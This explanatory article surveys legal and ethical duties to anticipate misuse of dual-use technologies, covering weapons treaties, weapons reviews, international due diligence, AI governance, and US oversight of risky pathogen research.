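# Duties to foresee the misuse of dual-use technologies before their capabilities are known

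## What is a duty to foresee misuse, and why impose it so early?

A dual-use technology can be used both for good purposes and to do serious harm. By the tenth century, the chemistry behind fireworks in imperial China was also used to make fire arrows for battle, according to an American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication on dual-use technology. Export law defines dual-use goods more narrowly, as those with both civilian and military uses, and the University of Southern Denmark's *Guidelines for Dual Use* require each researcher to check products and know-how against that definition. In biology and AI, the term usually has the wider meaning.

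Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. It differs from an accident, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory through a torn glove, and from a failure of control, such as an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it. The same virus or AI system may carry all of these risks, but misuse needs different safeguards because someone who intends harm plans around them.

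Some laws, treaties and policies impose an anticipatory duty to look for a technology's possible benefits and harms, and to act on the findings, before anyone has established what the technology can do. Criminal law mostly punishes misusers after the fact, whereas these duties fall on others, including states, scientists, exporters and AI developers.

In AI, a capability is something a system can do reliably enough to matter, such as writing working software or finding a weakness in a computer network. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts but discovers many of the model's capabilities only by testing. This is one reason European Union law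 ties certain duties to an amount of compute.

### The five elements of a duty

Suppose a country passes a law on software that can steer more than fifty drones at once. Before the first test flight, any company developing such software must assess the good and bad uses that a competent engineer could reasonably expect. It must send the assessment to the aviation authority and build in safeguards against the serious harms it has found. A company that fails to do so pays a fine and loses its licence to fly.

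This law has five elements, and so does almost any anticipatory duty:

- The bearer, the person or body that owes the duty, is the company.
- The trigger, the fact that brings the duty into force, is software for more than fifty drones.
- The foresight standard, the test of what the bearer should have expected, is what a competent engineer could reasonably expect.
- The required act is to assess, to notify the authority and to mitigate. A stricter law might require the company to refrain from building the software at all.
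- The consequence of a breach is the fine and the lost licence.

Suppose a company writes software that controls swarms of crop-spraying drones. Its engineers realise that a buyer could load poison instead of pesticide, so they prevent the drones from leaving registered farmland while spraying. They also record, as a benefit, that fewer farm workers will breathe in chemicals. Two years later, a blackmailer shuts down an airport by flying a swarm over it with empty tanks. The company had assessed, notified and mitigated the risk it found. Under the foresight standard, whether it broke the law depends on whether a competent engineer would have thought of airports before the first flight. That question would not arise if parliament had made companies pay for all harm done with their drones, because the company would then pay however careful it had been. Nor would it arise if the company had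 capped its software at fifty drones, because it would then have owed no such duty.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The drone law takes effect when everyone knows least about what swarms will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic reason for such early timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new enough to control, people do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

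In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson explains why a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and why the technology is hard to control later. A young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only once people build it into products, sell them widely and adjust their behaviour. By then, some groups have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

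A duty of foresight is attractive because it might produce some of the needed knowledge while a technology is still easy to control. Parson also points out that the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and collective. A developer therefore already has good reason to look for benefits, but may have little reason to look for harms without a legal duty.

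Requiring people to look for possible misuse does not give them the missing knowledge. A company can fill in a form about drone swarms without learning anything about them. Governments have tried similar requirements before, including formal technology assessments and environmental impact assessments. According to Parson, these rarely guided decisions as their designers had hoped, and some degraded into procedural requirements.

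Still, the dilemma is less severe in practice than its starkest wording suggests. Parson observes that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what exhaust gases do. Nobody could calculate every way that nuclear power or civil aviation might lead to disaster, but a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. The hard cases are those in which the mechanism of harm is new, the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or one loose name covers many different activities. The discovery in the 1970s that refrigerant gases could destroy ozone is an example of the first kind. Parson places AI and synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems, in the third.

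Misuse is usually hard to foresee because someone has to choose it, but some cases are clearer than others. If a new method makes a known poison easier to produce, toxicologists can describe the harm quite well, though they may not know who would want to use the method or whether those people could.

As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge preferred making decisions that people can correct to trying harder to predict. He advised keeping several technical options open, avoiding large fixed costs, and choosing systems in which mistakes show quickly and cost little to repair. The standard argument for early foresight thus comes, a little awkwardly, from a writer with little faith in forecasts. But his remedy still requires some foresight, because choosing a correctable option takes at least a rough idea of what might go wrong, and some acts, such as publishing a dangerous method, cannot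 be undone. Parson takes a middle position. He would let regulators act early on weak evidence, provided that they can later tighten or loosen the controls, and he would make it respectable for risk assessors to speculate, in a disciplined way, about how people might want to use a capability. He accepts that this shifts some authority from democratic bodies to technical experts.

### Precaution, due diligence and foreseeability

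Three legal ideas come up constantly in arguments about early duties, and it is easy to run them together.

Precaution concerns how much evidence people need before acting. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Williams-Jones explains that serious potential harms may justify action even under uncertainty. Under this principle, the aviation authority could require the farmland lock before anyone had misused a swarm. The principle does not settle how much the authority should require. Williams-Jones warns that too little precaution makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm and that too much stifles research, and he wants the response to be proportionate to the risk.

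Due diligence requires the bearer of the duty to do what a careful actor would do, and a court judges that conduct whatever the outcome. If the drone company consulted airport security staff and took their advice, it may have been diligent even though the blackmailer succeeded. A rival that copied its assessment from an old file was not diligent, even if nobody ever misuses its drones.

Misuse is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have expected it. Applying this test has been difficult for decades in product liability law, where "misuse" also covers careless and unintended use. *In Compliance Magazine*, a trade publication, recounts that the California Supreme Court, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, at first held manufacturers liable only for products unsafe in their intended use. Manufacturers now have to consider foreseeable misuse too, but how far they must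 go is unclear, and a judge and jury usually decide it after a trial. This is a difficulty for an anticipatory duty, because the developer has to apply the test beforehand, while the court applies it after the harm has occurred, when almost anything can look obvious.

Foreseeability often limits what due diligence requires, because a careful actor need not guard against what no one could expect. Precaution extends those requirements by lowering the amount of evidence needed for a possible harm to count.

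### Why answer for what someone else does?

The drone company did not shut the airport itself, so whether it is fair to place any burden on the company depends on an argument that philosophers have developed mainly for biologists.

Douglas and Savulescu (2010), in *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge*, begin by imagining a biologist who discovers a cheap way to produce synthetic viruses on outdated machines that are now everywhere, even in poor countries. Publishing the method could put many treatments within those countries' reach, but it could also let any malevolent group with one of the machines make vaccine-resistant smallpox. They define a dual-use dilemma as a case where the risk of harmful use is high enough that it is no longer clear whether anyone should pursue or spread the knowledge.

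Douglas and Savulescu respond to the objection that only those who use knowledge are responsible for its use. They say that arms dealers make the same excuse, and that it is often implausible when misuse is evident and avoidable. They also argue that publishing may have been wrong because of what it enabled, even if the scientist deserves no blame for a terrorist's later act. Even if misuse were irrelevant to the ethics of individual scientists, it would still matter for government policies on funding and regulating science. The distinction between blame and wrongness seems the most useful of these points for law, since it allows a legislature to require an assessment without treating researchers as accomplices.

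To work out how much care researchers owe, Kuhlau, Eriksson, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *Taking due care*, assessed six proposed obligations against five criteria for preventable harm. They concluded that life scientists are not responsible for preventing or responding to bioterrorism. They found it more reasonable to expect scientists to consider the negative implications of their own research, protect access to sensitive materials and knowledge, and report activities of concern. They limited responsibility to "foreseeable and highly probable harm", which fits the smallpox case badly. Misuse there may be quite improbable and the harm enormous, and a biologist who had to worry only about probable harms could arguably go ahead and publish.

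Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, considers heavier duties: to stop the research, study its dual-use applications, inform the authorities, and withhold results. The duty to study harmful applications can itself create risk, since a thorough study of how to misuse a virus could help someone misuse it.

Much therefore depends on which test a reviewer applies. Douglas and Savulescu distinguish a precautionary test (no serious risk of harm), a harm-benefit test (expected benefits outweigh expected harms) and a proactionary test (no clear and immediate risk of misuse). The smallpox method fails the precautionary test but might pass the proactionary one if nobody is known to be planning an attack. Only the harm-benefit test requires the reviewer to estimate benefits as carefully as harms. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Dark Side of Science*, likewise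 holds scientists responsible for foreseeable consequences, both good and bad. On that view, a biologist who shelves the method is responsible for the treatments lost as a result.

Whether researchers should bear this duty is also debatable. The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) argues that they should, because the person who generates the knowledge understands the subject best and, under Danish security rules, also determines its classification. But an expert on viruses may know little about terrorists. Williams-Jones adds that no single actor can oversee where knowledge travels, so institutions, funders and governments share the responsibility. Frida Kuhlau took up this problem in her later doctoral thesis, and Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013) reports her conclusion that scientists need training and organisational support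 to carry such duties.

### The objection from speculation

A duty to foresee misuse assumes that people can do better than guess at it. Critics doubt this, and they add that alarm about the future serves those who sell the technology and distracts from present harms. For synthetic biology, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* argues that fears of misuse are generally exaggerated and, worse, misplaced, which leads policymakers to adopt measures that do little for security. The paper traces these fears to the idea that engineering methods will make biology easy for unskilled people. The field's promoters rely on the same idea, so if it is wrong, both the benefits and the dangers are smaller than claimed.

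Melin (2021), in *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics*, accepts that some risk estimates are too high but takes certain risks seriously, including the creation and spread of known pathogenic viruses. He also notes that scientists and companies can have motives for understating risk. Some parties therefore have an interest in overstating the risk and others in understating it, and exposing a motive does not settle how large the risk is.

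The philosopher Seth Lazar answered the objection for AI in April 2025, though he conceded much of it. People are poor at predicting complex social events, especially when they try to infer a technology's effects from its internal properties. Some forecasters made this mistake when they expected AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions on its own. Lazar proposes staying within what he calls the technological horizon, the possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and the society that will use it. Within this horizon, an analyst takes a plausible extension of an existing system, holds present institutions roughly fixed, and identifies features that would make particular harms or benefits more likely, without making an overall prediction.

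Lazar's example is the AI agent, a system that carries out complex tasks without direct human supervision. Agents might stall for years, match a competent computer user, or far surpass one. An analyst can work through each case without knowing which will come true. In an economy dominated by large platform companies, for instance, capable agents would tend to concentrate power further. Lazar also wants to use this method to find good uses, because people will use general-purpose systems only for purposes they have thought of. He regards it as an empirical question whether concern for one problem distracts from another, and he notes that future harms may be the graver ones.

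Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works is less secure. Researchers warned early that careless machine learning would discriminate against minorities, developers corrected some systems, and the harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that literature might have feared. Lazar credits the warnings. He may be right, but the warnings may also have been exaggerated, and we can't observe what would have happened without them. His method may also work less well for misuse. Holding institutions fixed helps an analyst see how a technology will influence millions of ordinary users, but a single determined attacker need not follow any trend.

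The horizon is attractive as a limit on legal duties, though, because a developer would answer for plausible extensions of what already exists but not for everything imaginable. American policy on biological research similarly limits review to harms that scientists can "reasonably anticipate" on current understanding. The dispute is then over where the horizon lies. Lazar thinks that even AI capable of transforming every sector of society falls inside it, because such systems will probably resemble today's and come from the same companies, but he grants that reasonable experts disagree.

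## What must states foresee under international law?

The broadest international rules on future weapons require little foresight. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 ban substances according to their intended use, so the bans cover even weapons that governments did not predict. States must look ahead under other rules, including the laws of war and the general duty not to let serious harm cross their borders.

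### Banning agents that nobody has made

Under Article I of the BWC, each state undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article doesn't list specific agents or toxins. Lawyers call its test based on purpose a general-purpose criterion, and 189 states have accepted it, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

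Article II of the CWC works in the same way. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. It counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming, research or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The CWC's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must declare and open to inspection, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

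Suppose that in 2030 chemists at a defence ministry use a molecular design program to invent a nerve agent that appears in no schedule and no journal. It paralyses the muscles used for breathing, so it is a toxic chemical under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. If the chemists make a few milligrams to test the army's gas masks, the work is permitted because its purpose is protective and the quantity fits that purpose. If they make two hundred kilograms and load it into shells, they have made a chemical weapon, and they cannot claim to be testing masks because no such test needs that much. The convention's negotiators did not have to foresee this molecule for these rules to apply to it. A virus built from scratch raises the same questions of purpose and quantity under the BWC.

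States added the Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules only in 2019, a year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, blames Russian operatives for that attack. It also says Russia very probably killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, an unscheduled poison first found in frogs. Russia denies both accusations. Under the Convention, using either substance to kill someone counts as using a chemical weapon, whether or not the substance is scheduled.

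The purpose criterion has two weaknesses. Purpose is hard for outsiders to observe, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant may own the same fermenters. And the bans cover agents and the equipment designed to use them, whereas an AI model that could suggest a new nerve agent is neither a chemical nor a shell. States disagreed about the limits of "designed" long before AI. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the BWC covers, and the United States objected. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the United States held that the ban covers items whose design shows either that they could have no other use or that they were intended to be capable of the forbidden one. The ICRC comments that few items would meet these criteria. A general-purpose AI model has other uses, so on the American reading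 it would fall under the ban only if someone built or adapted it with weapons in mind. Both treaties also forbid a state to help anyone make such weapons, which would cover a government that knowingly gave a model to a weapons programme, but a government that simply failed to consider what a model could do is in a different position.

### Who watches the science?

A ban on agents that do not yet exist does little unless somebody notices when new science makes them feasible. The CWC has a permanent body for this, the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The board noted the growth of databases of biologically active chemicals in 2012, discussed AI at a workshop in 2017 and devoted a section of its 2018 report to it. In 2025, a temporary working group of fifteen experts spent a year on AI, and the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)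 contains their findings.

The experts gave the benefits of AI as much attention as the dangers. They want it to help OPCW staff read states' declarations and spot anomalies in them, identify chemicals from sensor data, and train inspectors in simulated plants. They also found that software for planning how to synthesise a molecule, or for predicting its toxicity, could reduce the expertise and time needed to design a toxic chemical. They were particularly interested in combining AI with automated laboratories. The signs of a weapons programme that inspectors have traditionally relied on may change once a laboratory needs less skilled manual work and can be run from another country.

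Among their sixteen recommendations, the experts proposed that OPCW staff keep a list of companies selling AI synthesis tools, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. They also proposed a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform. These steps are sensible, but they mostly give work to OPCW staff, who can raise awareness among software companies but can't give them orders. The experts also want the OPCW to explore AI tools that would find new routes to known warfare agents, particularly routes using uncontrolled chemicals. This recommendation is delicate because the results would help inspectors know what to look for but would be just as useful to a poisoner who obtained them.

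The working group deliberately considered only current and near-term developments, leaving out long-term speculation. It also concluded that the technology moves too fast for any single, time-limited assessment to remain sufficient. Continued monitoring needs money, however. According to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, the OPCW's Director-General told member states in November that about a quarter of the year's budget had not arrived. She had asked every division to pause operational activities from the start of December. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the UK government says it wants states to update the treaty's verification system for new technology, including at the 2028 review conference.

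The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its review conferences, held roughly every five years, must take new science into account. The International Science Council (2025) points out that they have relied on ad hoc panels and occasional papers from national delegations for advice. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and its tasks included designing a permanent mechanism for scientific advice.

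The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) probably contains the most direct language on foreseeing misuse in any disarmament negotiation. States "are encouraged to make voluntary use" of foresight and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) to "anticipate and provide early warning" of technologies that people could misuse. Of the five elements of an anticipatory duty, this language includes a bearer and a suggested act, but no trigger, no standard of foresight and no consequence for a state that ignores the encouragement. The draft goes a little further on national measures to prevent the misuse of emerging technologies, treating them as necessary but leaving their content to each state.

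Negotiators had revised the draft many times by August 2026, when they met again in Geneva. Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) describes the session. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He saw security problems and medical opportunities in this, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. Delegates then agreed that the future science body would report to states every year and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects. They did not settle how to balance the experts by region and gender, or how far the new bodies would have to work by consensus. The secretariat counted 93.5 per cent of the text as agreed, either formally or informally. But every agreement lapses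 if the report as a whole fails, and a single delegation can block the report.

The remaining disputes have little to do with foresight. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies transfers as the hardest. Some states want easier access to biological materials and know-how for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports. The working group has five days of meetings left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The following conference is due in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

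In *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the expert Cassidy Nelson wants the new body to take AI and the life sciences as its first theme. She argues that developers update AI models within weeks, while diplomatic cycles take years. The timetable supports her point, since even success in December would not produce a first scientific report for some time. James Lewis is more dismissive of diplomacy, and in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) he calls proposals for an international agreement against using AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". An advisory body is a far more modest aim than such an agreement, yet the working group designing it, along with measures on six other subjects, has still not finished after more than fifty working days of meetings. This suggests that states will not soon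 accept a binding duty to assess AI under the BWC, though it doesn't prove Lewis right.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

The laws of war include a duty to assess new weapons early. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the protocol or any other international rule that binds the state.

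Consider a navy that wants a drone able to pick out enemy ships from camera images and attack them:

- During study, when the drone is still a sketch, lawyers ask whether any such system could tell a warship from a ferry. If not, the design would be indiscriminate, and the navy should change or drop it.
- During development, engineers test prototypes, and the lawyers compare the error rates with the places where the navy means to use the drone.
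- On acquisition, a second country that buys the finished drone must conduct its own review. "New" means new to the state concerned, and the buyer may have different treaty obligations or plan to fight in more crowded waters.
- On adoption, the navy may accept the drone with conditions, for example that crews release it only far from shipping lanes.

The foresight standard is quite narrow. According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use at the time of the review. They do not have to analyse every possible misuse, since people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. Article 36 therefore requires a state to assess whether its own planned use of the drone would be lawful, but not what a thief or terrorist might do with it.

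Compliance seems poor. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but researchers usually count about twenty or fewer states known to have a regular review procedure. The true figure may be higher, because states do not have to publish their reviews or reveal that they conduct them. This secrecy also means outsiders can rarely check whether a review changed anything. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

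A general-purpose AI model fits this scheme awkwardly. An air force that uses one to draft leave rosters has not acquired a means of warfare. If it connects the same model to a targeting system and lets it rank buildings for attack, there is a strong case that it must review at least the combined system, though lawyers disagree about software that only advises a commander. The supplier may also change the model every few weeks, and each significant change calls for a new review. Reviewers would also have to assess the model's "expected use", which is difficult when people buy it because they can find new uses for it.

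More specific rules may follow for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument on such weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts may recommend a binding treaty, but the states did not agree to negotiate one. The ICRC, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, called this a missed opportunity.

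### The duty to prevent harm across borders

States also owe each other duties that no weapons treaty sets out. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never found out who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania kept a close watch on the channel, must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. The court also held that every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

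Lawyers often summarise the Corfu Channel case with the phrase "knew or ought to have known", but the judges at the International Court of Justice were more cautious. They used nearly those words to explain that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge, though they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence. The court set out the wider test more firmly in 2007, in the case between Bosnia and Serbia. It held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, so a government cannot always avoid responsibility by failing to look for one.

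In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. The International Court of Justice held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. This made foresight a specific part of a state's duty of care. The state must assess the activity before work starts and keep monitoring it afterwards, though the court left the content of the assessment largely to national law. It found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties by failing to inform Argentina properly beforehand, but had not unlawfully polluted the river. Argentina received a declaration of the procedural breach, and the mill that had been built stayed open.

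In its 2015 ruling on a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court added a preliminary step. Before starting an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment, a state must check for a risk of significant harm, and if there is one, it must carry out the full assessment. This is helpful where little is known, because a government can't skip the full assessment by saying it never checked for a risk.

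The International Court of Justice went furthest in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It described the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as one of due diligence, and held that the standard is stringent for climate. How much care a state owes depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, the state's means, and the available science. The court also said that, as a precaution, a state should not delay measures to prevent serious or irreversible damage just because the science is not fully certain. A state may also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies, even though the companies' emissions are not its own acts. The opinion is not binding, but governments and other courts will give it great weight.

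### Can a state owe this duty while the harm is unknown?

When a company is about to train an AI model that may be able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the state's duty depends on the evidence available. If the health ministry already has tests showing that a smaller version gave such guidance, the state knows of a risk, and doing nothing would be hard to defend. If there are no tests, but the previous model came close and several experts have written to the ministry, the state ought at least to find out. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea addressed a similar degree of uncertainty in its 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining. It said a state would fail in due diligence if it disregarded "plausible indications of potential risks" merely because the evidence was insufficient. If nobody had any reason to connect the model with biology, the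 state has probably breached nothing, even if the outcome is terrible.

The duty can bind a state while the harm is still uncertain, though it cannot sensibly require a state to prevent something of which there is no sign. At the early stage, it mainly requires the state to inquire. This leaves much room for argument about which signs count.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument combines the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them, with precaution as a general principle of international law. If both steps hold, a state can't wait for proof of the danger before regulating AI.

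Precaution is the weaker step in the argument. Governments have long disagreed about whether it is a binding rule or just a sensible approach, and the seabed chamber spoke only of a trend towards making it customary law. The climate opinion helps Druzin and his co-authors less than one might expect, because it dealt with a harm whose cause was well established. The judges could rely on decades of measurements and on scientific reports that governments had approved, and no comparable evidence exists for extinction through AI.

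Others doubt whether due diligence exists as a general duty. Neil McDonald, in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019), argues that it is a standard of care within particular rules, so one must first identify a rule that requires it. His article is not about AI, but the objection still applies, since environmental cases do not automatically create a rule about software. States' treatment of cyberattacks supports him. In 2015, UN government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said in 2020 that he saw no state practice that would make the norm binding.

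How the harm crosses a border also matters. When the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, drafted articles on transboundary harm in 2001, it limited them to activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences", as when smoke drifts over a border. Offering an AI model online has no comparable physical effect, and any harm depends on a stranger's decision to misuse the model. A defender of the duty could reply that Albania was responsible for mines that an unknown party had laid. That reply seems fair when a government knows of a specific danger on its territory, but it is much less convincing for a general-purpose product with millions of lawful users.

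### Horizon scanning under the biodiversity convention

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which protects species and ecosystems, have tried to make foresight routine. They have worried about synthetic biology for years. In 2018 they agreed that they needed "broad and regular horizon scanning", and in 2022 they set up a process for it. Experts gather, organise and assess information on new developments, then report to the parties. They must consider potential positive effects as well as negative ones, which few other regimes in this field require so plainly.

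The expert group singled out the combination of AI with synthetic biology, among other subjects. At their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties put much of their effort into a plan to build skills and share technology with developing countries. In horizon scanning, delegates from countries with few laboratories may fear missing the benefits of a technology at least as much as suffering its harms. The parties scheduled their next conference for October 2026 in Yerevan, Armenia.

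The process mainly concerns effects on nature and only marginally addresses deliberate misuse. Its duties fall on the parties collectively, so no single state breaks the law if the experts overlook something. The United States, home to much of the world's synthetic biology industry, is not a party to the convention.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it the day it opened, but they must ratify it to be bound by its duties. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

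Under Article 16, each party must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This duty is anticipatory because the measures must take account of "actual and potential impacts". They must also take account of how severe and probable those impacts are, and the context in which people will use the system. Assessors must document their work and repeat it over the system's life. Where appropriate, states must require testing before first use and again after a significant change.

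The treaty's exceptions exclude much of the activity relevant to misuse. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and keep it in-house without being subject to the risk duty, even though such a model might be a particular target for theft. For private companies, each state may choose between applying the treaty's obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures".

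### How treaty duties reach companies

A software company cannot breach the BWC because only states are parties to it, but Article IV obliges each state party to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its territory. Article VII of the CWC more explicitly requires states to pass criminal laws that bind people and companies within their jurisdiction, and to apply those laws to their nationals abroad. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged all UN members, including those outside the treaties, to outlaw the acquisition of biological and chemical weapons by non-state actors and to control related materials.

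In Britain, the Biological Weapons Act 1974 repeats the purpose-and-quantity test in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention almost word for word and makes offenders liable to life imprisonment. Laws of this kind work well against someone who makes a toxin for use as a weapon, but they do not cover a developer who releases a general-purpose model without intending it for weapons or considering whether others might. To require developers to consider this, a government needs separate legislation, research-funding conditions or export licences, and these rules may differ greatly between countries.

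The ministerial statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul linked the risk of AI-assisted weapons to the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, written around the same time, found no multilateral agreement that advanced AI is a dual-use technology. The centre also asked whether the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) or AI regulators would act first if an AI model turned out to be good at designing chemical weapons. The OPCW's mandate covers chemical weapons however people make them, but its inspectors may lack the skills to test a model. An AI regulator may have those skills but no mandate under the CWC.

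## What must a biologist foresee before an experiment?

The weapons treaties leave each government to decide what its scientists must foresee. The United States imposes this duty mainly through the conditions of its research grants, and it has issued five sets of rules since 2012. Biologists who take federal money must judge, before an experiment starts, whether it might produce something dangerous. This requirement mostly doesn't apply to laboratories funded entirely by private money.

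### From seven experiments to a ban

In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out. They were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
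- change the range of hosts it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The Fink committee listed experimental results rather than microbes, so its list could cover organisms that nobody had yet made, as the purpose criterion in the treaties could.

The first big test came in 2011, after two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The argument over the work began only after the viruses had been made. A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then supported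 publication of revised papers in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the political use of the phrase "gain of function", meaning a change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, to these two projects.

The 2012 policy told federal agencies to review the research they funded on fifteen dangerous agents and toxins for seven kinds of worrying result. In 2014 the government extended the duty to scientists and their universities. According to Medical Xpress (2014), officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on the fifteen agents and found that only a handful met the criteria. Andrew Hebbeler, of the White House science office, said the government wanted scientists to check too because they know their own research best and because new concerns may arise after the government finishes its review.

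After several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some influenza and coronavirus experiments in 2014. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a system in which funding agencies referred work likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens to a health department committee. By early 2023 that committee had reviewed only three projects. This may have been because very little research of this kind existed, or because the agencies, which decided what to refer, read the criteria too narrowly. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, because it excludes projects that agencies considered but did not refer.

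Dissatisfaction with this system, and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, led to the 2024 policy. It widened the range of experiments needing review but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The day before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules applied in the meantime. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

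Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, had earlier told the Senate that officials had re-examined and revised the framework for more than twenty years (Wolinetz, 2024). She meant this as a defence, but it also means that the rules may change twice before a five-year project produces results.

### What "reasonably anticipated" means

Under the 2024 policy, a project needed extra review if one of the listed results could be "reasonably anticipated". That policy is no longer in force, but the new one keeps this standard. The fullest explanation of it is still the U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), which explains the definition phrase by phrase in Part B.3.

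The expectations that count are generally those of "individuals with scientific expertise relevant to the research in question". Scientists may disagree about what an experiment will do, and under the guidance, the judgement of several is preferable to that of one. The principal investigator, who leads the project, does not have to consult anyone, but she does have to consider the range of views that qualified colleagues would probably hold. This stops her from relying on a theory that nobody else believes, though no one can check which views she considered.

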